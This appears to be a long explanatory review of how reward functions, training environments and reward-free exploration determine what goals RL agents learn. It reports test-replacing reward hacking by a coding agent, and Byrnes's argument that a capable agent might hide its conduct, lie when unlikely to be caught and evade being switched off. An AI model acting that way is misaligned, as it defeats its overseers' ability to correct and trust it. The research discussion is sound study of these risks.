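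In practice, the harder problem is getting the morally relevant facts, such as who paid what, into the state. The theorems assume they are already there. A robot that sees through a camera has no variable for consent or humiliation, and even the right penalty for scuffing a wall is hard to set. Designers can instead train a second network to predict people's judgements and use its output as the reward, but Subramani and colleagues note that many such methods also assume a Markov reward. That assumption is doubtful, because people's ratings tend to depend on the agent's overall behaviour as well as its latest action. Designers might also define the target in terms of concepts the agent has learned, but they would have to wait until it has learned them.

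## Whether an agent trained by reward adopts the value it was given

Suppose a committee has chosen a value, and engineers have found a reward function that expresses it. They train an agent until it collects nearly all the available reward. The agent may still pursue a different goal, because training scores only what it does in the situations it meets, and several goals can lead to the same behaviour in all of them. The difference would appear only when the agent met a new situation. This problem can arise even when the reward function expresses the value perfectly, and even in agents that have never seen human text.

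### Two ways to get the wrong goal

The CoastRunners agent never finished its boat race because its designers had chosen a reward that it could earn by driving in circles. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) describes a coding agent that earns points when its code passes a set of tests, but can also earn them by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. In both cases the reward doesn't match what the designers wanted, and the remedy is to change the reward.

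In goal misgeneralization, a different failure, the reward is correct, but the agent learns to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training, such as the lamp above the right shelf in the warehouse. Researchers call this a proxy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the feedback as underspecified rather than incorrect, because more than one goal fits all of it. The difference between the two failures is also visible in the agent's score. According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), an agent that games its specification keeps scoring well by the written reward, but one with a misgeneralized goal scores badly when pursuing the proxy no longer earns the reward.

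A low score doesn't prove that an agent has the wrong goal, since it may be lost. Langosco and colleagues therefore test whether the agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a "device" that follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. If the score is low but the pursuit of a reward explains the path better, they call it goal misgeneralization. They tried this on artificial paths in a small grid. The method gave a probability above 99.9% that a path leading straight to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path that wandered at random.

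Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that it could do the task after a little extra training. Their definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally or to have anything like a desire. The boundaries remain somewhat vague. For instance, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues never formally define how low a "low" reward has to be.

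### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents from scratch for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, using only screen pixels as input. They rewarded the agents with 10 points for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the intended goal exactly. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

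They then put the coin in random places. The agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They collected some coins, apparently by accident. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, the agent's score hardly changed.

Training on a hundred thousand different levels had not helped, because they varied in everything except the position of the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it, and raising that share helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin at varying positions in the rightmost fifth of each level could handle coins placed anywhere.

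The fix isn't always so easy. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and these agents learned to go to the corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, although by then location was no longer a reliable guide.

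In another maze, the proxy, collecting keys, was a useful step towards the goal of opening chests. Each chest used up one key and earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, though they needed only half the keys. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

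The CoinRun agent learns both a policy and a value function. Across 950 images, the value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. So the value function had learned to assign high value to being near the end wall. The researchers then made that wall permeable. If the policy had shared the value function's proxy, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. It reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right.

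The agent had therefore learned two different proxies from one correct reward, and neither was the coin. This means that checking an agent's values by reading its value function may give a wrong impression of what the agent will do.

### What the agent learns from an ambiguous lesson

In the experiments described so far, the designers clearly wanted the coin, the cheese or the chests. Langosco and colleagues also tried a case in which the intended goal is open to interpretation. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and the reward was the same either way. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result, but only after simplifying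 the maze.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape. Some agents had a single goal, such as a red cross, while others trained on one goal and then on a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Shape generally mattered more than colour.

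Nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, so its choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score and assuming that the agent picks object $A$ over object $B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores. If an agent's choices went round in circles, no set of scores would fit them. In fact, scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. An agent that had only ever trained on one or two goals came out with a fairly consistent ranking of two dozen objects, including some with colours and shapes it had never seen. Its designers had chosen the top of that ranking at most.

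The order of training also mattered. Agents still favoured features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked those features. When the two goals shared a feature, agents learned less about the second goal's new features. For example, an agent trained to go to red crosses will already approach a red ring because it is red, so training on red rings teaches it little about rings. If a committee supplies its target after engineers have trained the agent on another, the agent may therefore adopt a mixture of the two.

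These effects follow a pattern. Brown and Young built a model that uses a few numbers to roughly track how much the agent values each feature, and simulates how training would change them. It predicted the agents' preferences well from their training history alone, even for kinds of training sequence it hadn't been fitted to. This is far from predicting the goals of a system that runs a warehouse, but it suggests that designers may be able to work out in advance what a given course of training will teach.

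### Searching for situations that tell two goals apart

If designers knew the proxy, they could include situations in which it fails, but they usually don't know it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a way to find such situations automatically. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall well short on the true goal. A maze with the cheese away from the corner is an example.

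The paper's first theorem explains why ordinary training can miss the problem. Suppose the best possible score in any level is at most 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training stops once an agent's average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, it can stop with this agent when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. For example, if one training level in a thousand is distinguishing, ignoring the cheese lowers the average score by at most 0.001.

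The alternative is to judge the agent by its worst level. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the gap between the best possible score there and its own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary will find mazes with the cheese outside the corner, so nobody has to guess that corners are the problem. The second theorem guarantees that the resulting policy is safe from goal misgeneralization. In the basic setting, some policy does as well as possible in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero has a regret of at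 most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it might meet later.

Real adversaries are less thorough than ideal ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested ordinary and regret-based training in three grid worlds modelled on the earlier experiments. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not always enough. In the cheese maze, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The best version, which could also edit levels and knew the highest possible score in each, succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

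Without that knowledge, the program has to estimate the highest possible score from the agent's own past attempts. In the keys-and-chests world, the agent was unlikely to score high by chance in the distinguishing levels, so the estimates were poor. As a result, the version that edits levels did worse than ordinary training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the method also assumes the reward is correct in the rare situations the adversary finds. This is a large assumption, because a badly written reward is most likely to go wrong in unusual situations. Searching for these situations helps with goal misgeneralization only to the extent that the designers have avoided specification gaming.

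There are other remedies. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) kept learning in the changed levels without any information about reward, and learned to go for the coin. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping every goal that fits the training data and asking a person when those goals would lead to different actions, though such an agent might ask too often to be useful. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes policies written as decision trees, which people can read. In one grid world, people could see from the tree, before any further testing, that the agent hadn't learned the general goal. But when the goal or the obstacles moved, the agent got stuck, which by the definitions above is closer to incompetence than to a wrong goal.

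### Choosing an environment is part of choosing a value

These experiments show that two laboratories could use the same reward function and train agents that pursue different goals, because one always put the coin at the end and the other moved it around. The reward function determines only part of an agent's values, and the training environment determines some of the rest, usually without anyone having thought of it as a decision about values.

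Like a language model trained on a text corpus, the agent picks up things that happened to go together in its training data. But an environment like CoinRun has a much narrower influence, because an agent can only acquire proxies made from features of its world. An agent trained there might learn to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, but it won't learn to admire Hitler, because a world of walls and coins contains no villains to imitate.

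The influence is broader when the environment contains other agents. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that another team had trained without human data to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, a partner bot often showed it the order. When the researchers replaced this bot with one that always took a wrong order, the agent still followed it, even though it could observe the penalties, and did far worse than if it had moved at random. Nobody had rewarded the agent for following others, but it had met only reliable guides in training. An agent trained in a richer simulated society could presumably pick up other social habits this way, including morally important ones.

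A second difference is that engineers can deliberately vary an environment. Brown and Young could train on every combination of goals that interested them, and moving a coin takes a small change to the program that generates levels. Developers can filter a text corpus or add to it, but they can't easily produce a second internet in which honesty goes with different traits.

This advantage is largest in simulation, where the designers control everything, though even there they have to think of what to vary. It shrinks when an agent learns in the real world. Shah and colleagues list some features that stay fixed in any realistic training, such as the absence of a major world war. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user who liked meeting friends there. When the pandemic begins, it keeps booking restaurants and tries to talk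 her out of video calls.

Postponing the choice of values adds a complication, because whether a level is distinguishing depends on the goal. Levels that separate the coin from the end wall may not separate coins from other round, yellow things. Engineers who build an environment before the committee has chosen a goal therefore can't check whether it would teach that goal. They can make the environment as varied as possible, or keep the level generator and produce suitable levels after the choice, but the second option requires training the agent further.

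It isn't clear how often agents will learn the wrong goal when nobody designs the training to cause it. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were deliberately designed to show the failure and so provide little evidence of how likely it is. The experiments do establish that a correct reward and a high training score aren't enough to show that an agent has the intended goal.

### Rewards from measured results

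One response is to let people correct the agent's goal as they go. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that agents will soon learn mainly from their own experience and that their rewards should come from it too. With language models, human raters typically judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton think this limits the agent to ideas the raters can already appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure results. For example, the agent would ask the person who ate a cake whether it was good, rather than ask an expert whether the recipe looks good. Rewards could also be based on exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profits or a user's heart rate.

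An agent that maximised one such signal wouldn't be much use as a general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and puts out a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The user's feedback then adjusts the network itself. This gives two levels of optimisation, which can be written as

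$$\max_{\phi}\; U(\pi_\phi) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi} J_\phi(\pi)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the weights of the reward network, $J_\phi(\pi)$ for the total reward the network gives a policy $\pi$, and $U$ for the user's satisfaction with the resulting agent. The agent learns mostly at the lower level, from measured signals, and a small amount of human feedback guides the upper level.

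If this worked, it would strongly support the simple thesis. People could set a goal in ordinary words and revise it while the system was running. Silver and Sutton count this as a safety benefit. If an agent began to turn everything into paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and adjust them when someone exploits them. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

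Byrnes agrees that powerful AI may well come from agents like these, but he thinks the plan would fail. He begins with specification gaming. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. Silver and Sutton can answer that the user would complain and the reward would change. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop, in which developers train the agent, see what it does and, if they don't like the result, switch it off, change something and try again. He thinks this works very well today and will keep working for some time.

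He argues that correction stops working once an agent plans well enough to take its developers into account. An agent with the wrong goal would see their intervention as an obstacle and prepare for it. It might hide what it is doing until people can no longer switch it off. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the corrections can produce a good enough goal before the agent becomes able to evade them, as Silver and Sutton's plan requires. The experiments with coins and mazes can't settle this, because none of those agents could model its developers.

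### Not lying and not getting caught

Byrnes has another objection, about what the corrections teach. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he argues that a negative reward for lying is the same thing as a negative reward for getting caught lying, even though the first seems like a good idea and the second a bad one. The penalty can only follow if someone or something detects the lie.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a lie gains the agent 2 points whether or not anyone detects it, and detection brings a penalty of 100. If the chance of detection is $q$, the average result of lying is

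$$2 - 100q$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is below 2%. An agent that lies only when it is almost sure to get away with it will earn more than an honest one. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that a powerful agent would end up with the rule against getting caught. It would then behave well for as long as people were watching and turn on them when it had the chance.

Better detection of lies would help, but it might not be enough. If the overseers catch every lie during training, the reward correctly favours honesty, but the agent may still learn the wrong goal, a problem called goal misgeneralization. "Be honest" and "say what the overseers will judge to be honest" produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later, when the overseers start to make mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback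 may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct. The theorem does not establish how likely this is.

A possible reply is that honesty is easier to learn. To lie safely, an agent has to predict when people will notice, and an agent that never lies doesn't need that skill. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, but here the intended goal may be the easier one. An agent that is often caught lying early in training might therefore learn to be honest. This seems plausible for a weak agent but is less reassuring for a strong one, which would easily predict its overseers and discover that some lies earn more reward.

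Byrnes argues that a flawed reward is more dangerous in an agent that learns from scratch than in today's language models. He considers the objection that developers already train language models with rewards based on human judgements of good and bad behaviour, and that pushing this too hard only makes a model print the same word over and over. He replies that reinforcement learning in these models only has to select among behaviours that pretraining has already supplied, and that developers deliberately keep its influence small. In an agent that learns from scratch, the reward has to shape all of the behaviour, so its influence must be much stronger. He thinks a reinforcement learning algorithm good enough to do this would turn a flawed reward into competent pursuit of a strange goal.

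If Byrnes is right, human text has a benefit that arguments for postponing the choice of values tend to omit. A language model that acts kindly is mostly reproducing the behaviour of people, whose kindness is usually sincere. An agent trained without such text has no comparable source of sincerity, and its good behaviour is evidence only that good behaviour was rewarded. Separating learning from values more cleanly may therefore make the chosen value harder to instil. However, Byrnes's argument does not justify his near-certainty about the outcome, which depends on how an algorithm that nobody has yet invented would generalise.

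The ambiguity is also more serious for some values than for others. A simulated warehouse records every collision, so the designers can penalise even those that no camera would catch. But whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and no record of the simulated world contains that. To penalise lying, the designers would have to look inside the agent. Shah and colleagues suggest using tools that reveal a network's internal computation to find and penalise deception, but warn that training might then produce an agent that deceives the tools as well. Byrnes also wants rewards to depend on more than outward behaviour, and looks to the innate drives of the human brain for a model.

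### What continual learning can correct

Byrnes is less worried than many researchers about ordinary goal misgeneralization. The agents in the experiments above were tested after training, with their weights fixed, but the agents that he, Silver and Sutton have in mind never stop learning. If such an agent ran past a coin, it would not get the reward, and its value function would start to change. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that as soon as the agent does something new, it is no longer outside the range of its training.

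Byrnes makes two exceptions. Some actions are irreversible, such as permanently changing one's own reward function, so a later correction comes too late. An agent may also deliberately avoid the experience that would correct it. His example is a person who refuses a drug for fear of becoming addicted. The brain's innate reward function would score the drug highly, but the person's learned values count against it, and because the person never takes it, the reward never changes those values.

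An experiment by Shah and colleagues fits this account well. Their agent earned reward by chopping trees in a grid world that never reset, and it kept learning as it acted. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best policy was to leave some alone. At first the agent was so clumsy that any improvement at chopping earned it more reward, and it learned to chop as fast as possible. In most runs it then cut down every tree. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to chop sustainably. It could recover because a tree still occasionally grew back. In a version where nothing grew once the last tree was gone, the agent cut them all down and had no further chance to learn.

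Continual learning also corrects an agent only towards the current reward. The agent will learn to collect the coin, but it will also learn which lies go unpunished. If people change the reward after years of deliberation, the agent will be corrected only if it meets situations in which the new reward differs from the old one. An agent that could foresee this effect might avoid those situations, much as people avoid the drug.

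## Learning about the world first and choosing the goal afterwards

The agents in the last section learned how to act and what to aim for from the same reward, so any ambiguity in the reward affected everything they learned. Some researchers have tried withholding the reward until the agent knows its environment. Their results are the closest thing to a proof that the choice of a goal can wait.

### Exploring without a reward

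*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes (fixed-length runs that each start afresh) and records which state followed each action. It receives no outside reward. In the planning phase, someone names a reward function, and the agent has to compute a nearly optimal policy from its records alone.

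Random wandering is a poor way to explore because it can take exponentially long to reach distant states. The algorithm instead goes through the states one at a time. For each state, it sets a temporary reward of 1 for being there and 0 for being anywhere else, and uses an ordinary RL method to learn policies that reach it. It then runs these policies in random order, counts how often each action led from one state to another, and turns the counts into a table of estimated probabilities. Once the real reward function is available, a standard planning method uses this table to compute a policy.

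Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy will earn within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible total reward. This holds for every reward function that gives between 0 and 1 at each step, and for any number of them in succession, even if someone picks each one after seeing what the last one led to. The agent doesn't need to explore again when the reward function changes.

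This is about as close to neutral learning as a system could get. The temporary rewards are goals of a sort, but the designers can discard the policies that pursued them and keep only the table. It is also easier to get the system to adopt the chosen goal faithfully, because the planning method uses the reward function directly and doesn't have to infer the goal from a sample of rewarded situations.

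### The price of postponing

In an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, exploring without a reward takes roughly $S^2A$ episodes, ignoring factors for episode length and the accuracy required. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. An agent that knows its reward from the start needs only about $SA$ episodes, so postponing the choice multiplies the experience required by about $S$.

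Intuitively, the extra factor arises because an agent that has to be ready for any reward needs the probability of every possible next state, since any of them might turn out to matter. If the reward is known, the agent needs only one number for each action in each state, which is how good the next state will be on average.

In a small warehouse with 1,000 states and 10 actions, $SA$ is 10,000 and $S^2A$ is 10 million. If an episode takes a minute, the robot needs about a week for $SA$ episodes and 19 years for $S^2A$. These times are only orders of magnitude because they leave out other factors. A thousand simulated robots running side by side would cut the 19 years to a week, but a company with one real robot would find 19 years too long to wait.

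Ridel and Cohen (2026) prove in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that the factor $S$ is also unavoidable in the more general case where the environment's behaviour can differ from one step of an episode to the next. They show that if the eventual reward will come from a limited list that the agent knows while it explores, the amount of exploration needed falls back to about $SA$. The list can be fairly long, since its length may grow as any fixed power of the number of states. So a parliament that could agree on a few thousand candidate goals, and wanted more time to choose among them, would need little extra exploration, while one that wanted to keep every option open would need the full extra factor of $S$.

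The amount of extra data an agent needs when its goal is chosen afterwards also depends on how regular the environment is. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that no extra data is needed in linear Markov decision processes, where a known set of features determines both the rewards and the chances of moving from state to state.

This kind of exploration also has practical uses outside debates about ethics. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a regulator who has to judge a system by several safety criteria after the data have been collected.

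### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, and that number grows quickly. Ten sensors with ten possible readings each give ten billion states, and no number of robots could gather experience on the scale of that number squared. Each state must also include anything the later reward depends on, such as the price the first customer paid in the shop example.

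The agent has to try every action many times in every state it has a reasonable chance of reaching. Jin and colleagues let it skip states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, because with rewards between 0 and 1 those states hardly affect the total. Learning is harder when some outcomes matter far more than others. Suppose a committee considers a certain rare accident a million times worse than a late parcel. If the accident counts as 1, the parcel counts as one millionth, and the guarantee covers parcels only if the margin $\varepsilon$ is smaller than that. The number of episodes grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so a thousandfold improvement in accuracy takes a million times as many episodes. The same is true for an agent with a known reward, but postponing the choice of reward multiplies the number of episodes by $S$.

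The most troubling assumption is that exploring does no lasting harm. Every episode starts afresh, so in the theorem a collision is just one more observation. A real robot that had to learn what happens when it drives into a ladder would do so repeatedly, with people on the ladder. It would have no reason to avoid this, because nobody would yet have told it that people matter.

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) finds that an agent needs almost no extra experience to keep its exploration safe. Somebody still has to define "safe" before the exploring starts. In the real world, then, people would have to settle some prohibitions first and could leave only the positive goals until later.

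### Goals as weights

A table with a row for every state is impractical for most robots, and planning from scratch for each new reward takes time. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more compact way to store what an agent has learned. The designers list features of what can happen at each step, such as "delivered a parcel" and "passed too close to a person". They write the features as a vector $\phi$ and the goal as a vector of weights $w$, so that the reward at each step is $\phi \cdot w$. The agent then learns its successor features, the discounted total of each feature that it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on:

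$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,\phi_1 + \gamma \phi_2 + \gamma^2 \phi_3 + \dots \mid s,a\,\right]$$

The value of the action, which researchers write as $Q$, is then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

All the knowledge of the environment is in $\psi$ and the goal is in $w$. If the goal changes, the agent replaces $w$ and multiplies again.

Suppose a warehouse robot has stored two policies. Over a shift, the fast policy delivers 10 parcels and passes too close to someone 4 times, while the careful one delivers 6 parcels and passes too close once. The managers first give each parcel a weight of 1 and each close pass a weight of −1. After a complaint, they change the weight of a close pass to −2.

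| Policy | Parcels | Close passes | Value at weights (1, −1) | Value at weights (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Careful | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The robot switches from the fast policy to the careful one as soon as the weight changes, and nobody retrains anything.

The agent can also combine its stored policies. In each state, it estimates the value of every action under every policy and takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the estimates are exact, the resulting behaviour is at least as good as the best stored policy and can be better than all of them.

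This partly solves the problem of the game-playing agent that learned to win and then had to lose. Flipping the sign of its values left it unable to tell move A, which wins at once, from move B, which still allows it to lose. It can choose correctly if it has also stored a policy that loses after B. With a single feature, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, changing the weight from 1 to −1 gives B a value of −1 under the winning policy and +1 under the losing one. The agent uses the higher value for B, so it plays B and loses.

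But it can do this only because someone had already trained it to lose. Barreto and colleagues make the point precise. If the agent has optimal policies for goals with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and exact estimates of their successor features, then its shortfall on a new goal $w$ is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the feature vector. The shortfall shrinks as the new goal gets closer to one the agent has practised. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction in front equals 200, so the bound is informative only for goals that are very close to an old one.

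The method did much better in experiments than the bound suggests. In one, an agent picked up objects of three kinds on its way through four rooms, and the researchers changed the reward for each kind 250 times. The agent collected more than twice as much reward per task as it did with an earlier method that also reused old policies. In another, a simulated arm with two joints trained on reaching 4 targets and also got better at reaching 8 others, for which it had learned no separate policy.

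### Asking for something that isn't on the list

Suppose the robot can take either of two routes at night. Both yield 10 parcels and 4 close passes, but one goes over a metal ramp and wakes the neighbours. Noise isn't among the features, so the two routes have the same $\psi$ and get the same value whatever weights the managers choose. To let the managers favour the quieter route, the engineers would have to add noise to the list of features and then learn new successor features for every stored policy.

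Barreto and colleagues note that the format isn't restrictive in itself, since any reward function can be one of the features, but someone has to think of that function beforehand. They also let an agent learn its own features from its first 20 tasks in the four rooms, and this version reached good performance even sooner than the version with a perfect list. However, features learned from earlier goals will tend to suit goals of the same kind. An agent whose first 20 tasks all concerned speed would be unlikely to learn a feature for noise.

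### From a reward to a policy without a list

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, do without a list. Their agent learns where each course of action leads. For a policy $\pi$, let $M^\pi(s,a,s')$ be the discounted time the agent can expect to spend in state $s'$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. If the reward depends only on the state, the value of the action is

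$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\, r(s')$$

Storing $M$ for every policy and every pair of states would take far too much memory. The forward-backward method approximates it as a product of two vectors that neural networks learn:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

The forward vector $F$ describes where the agent is heading, and the backward vector $B$ describes how it can get to a state. The factor $\rho(s')$ is the share of $s'$ in the training data. The task vector $z$ stands for a goal, and each $z$ comes with its own policy $\pi_z$. A new goal goes through the system like this:

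1. Before anyone names a reward, the networks learn $F$ and $B$ from recorded transitions, using a great many randomly chosen task vectors.
2. When the reward function $r$ arrives, a program multiplies $r(s)$ by $B(s)$ for each recorded state and takes the average. The result is the task vector $z_r$.
3. In every state, the agent takes the action with the highest value of $F(s,a,z_r)\cdot z_r$.

Substituting the product into the formula for $Q$ shows why this works. The sum of $\rho(s')\,r(s')\,B(s')$ over all states is the average from step 2, so the value of an action under the policy for $z_r$ is $F(s,a,z_r)\cdot z_r$. In step 3 the agent therefore takes the best action for the new reward, assuming it will keep following the same policy. A policy that already takes the best action by its own value estimates can't be improved, so it is optimal. This avoids the sign-flipping agent's mistake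 because the estimates for each goal assume the agent will follow the policy for that goal.

Touati and Ollivier prove that the policy is optimal for any bounded reward if the training is perfect, and otherwise falls short of optimal in proportion to the training error. Setting a goal can be simple. To send the agent to one place and keep it out of another, someone subtracts a multiple of $B$ for the forbidden place from $B$ for the target.

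Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of a state and an action. The small warehouse would need 10,000 dimensions, and an environment with continuous positions would need infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the predicted values are always arbitrarily wrong for some reward functions.

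Many goals nevertheless need very few features. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) gives the example of an agent that can step left or right around a ring of places. Two features, the sine and cosine of its position, are enough for it to reach any place on the ring, however many there are. This works because places close together on the ring are also easy to reach from one another. For the same reason, goals that depend on where the agent ends up tend to fit into short vectors. A goal that depends on a brief event with little effect on later movement, such as an insult, would probably be among the first that a short vector fails to represent.

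Touati and Ollivier point out that the method treats a reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. If the managers add a penalty for noise and $B$ doesn't track noise, the program still produces a task vector without any warning, and the robot behaves as if there were no penalty. With a list of features, the managers would at least have noticed that noise was missing.

Translating the reward into a task vector can introduce other errors. Many systems use least squares, which picks the vector that best reproduces the reward on average over all recorded states. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this fit can be inaccurate in the highest-reward states, leaving the agent with a worse policy, and proposes a correction.

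Goal misgeneralization can also recur at this point. If people set the goal by scoring recorded situations, and the coin is at the end of the level in all of them, their scores fit the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end wall equally well. Fixing this takes less work than in ordinary training if the representation already distinguishes the coin from the wall, because someone can score a few situations with the coin elsewhere and compute the average again.

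### How well it works in simulation

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier tested the forward-backward method and ten versions of successor features on 13 tasks. The tasks involved a maze and three simulated bodies, which had to stand, walk, run, jump or flip. Each system trained without rewards on records that other programs had collected while exploring. The researchers then revealed each task, usually as 10,000 recorded states with a reward for each, and the system had to act without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning.

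The comparison was a standard RL algorithm trained on the same records with the rewards included from the start. The forward-backward method reached 81% of that algorithm's score on average, and 85% with the most suitable set of records. The next-best method reached 74%. Postponing the goal therefore lowered the score by about a fifth in these environments, but let the same trained system take on every task.

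A committee might find this useful even before it had chosen a goal. Two factions could score the same 10,000 situations differently and watch both resulting policies the same afternoon.

The tests were small, as Touati and colleagues acknowledge, and the environments had no randomness. The vectors had 50 dimensions, or 100 in the maze. The methods also can't handle tasks that call for actions very different from those in the records, so their success depends a good deal on who or what collected the records.

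### Curiosity as a source of experience

Exploration programs often use curiosity, meaning that they reward an agent for finding things out. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) built Plan2Explore, an agent that learns a world model from camera images. As *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes it, the agent trains several predictors of the next step and measures how much their predictions differ. Where the predictions differ, the agent still has something to learn. Earlier curious agents detected that a place was new only after reaching it, but Plan2Explore uses its model to look ahead for places it expects to be new.

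When Sekar and colleagues then gave the agent new tasks, it adapted with little or no further experience and performed almost as well as an agent that had access to the rewards. *InDRiVE* (2025) applied the same idea to autonomous driving.

Whether curiosity counts as neutral learning depends on which parts of the agent the designers keep. An agent that seeks novelty has a goal. For example, a driving agent that seeks out situations it predicts badly has a reason to look for skids and near-collisions. If the designers keep only the world model and discard the policy that explored, they discard that goal too. But an agent that never stops learning, like the one Sutton wants to build, would have to keep some drive of this kind.

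### Human movement comes back in

Exploration works less well for complicated bodies. A humanoid that moves its joints at random falls over, so much of its recorded experience is of lying on the floor. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) note in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* that exploration without rewards is unlikely to yield useful experience for such bodies. When the recorded experience is too narrow, a forward-backward system tends to collapse to a few policies that do poorly on the tasks people care about.

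Meta therefore trained its simulated humanoid, Meta Motivo, with about 29 hours of recorded human movement. A second network learned to distinguish the humanoid's movements from the human ones, and the humanoid received a bonus for movements that could pass as human. The recordings had no goals or rewards attached and only made some ways of moving more likely than others.

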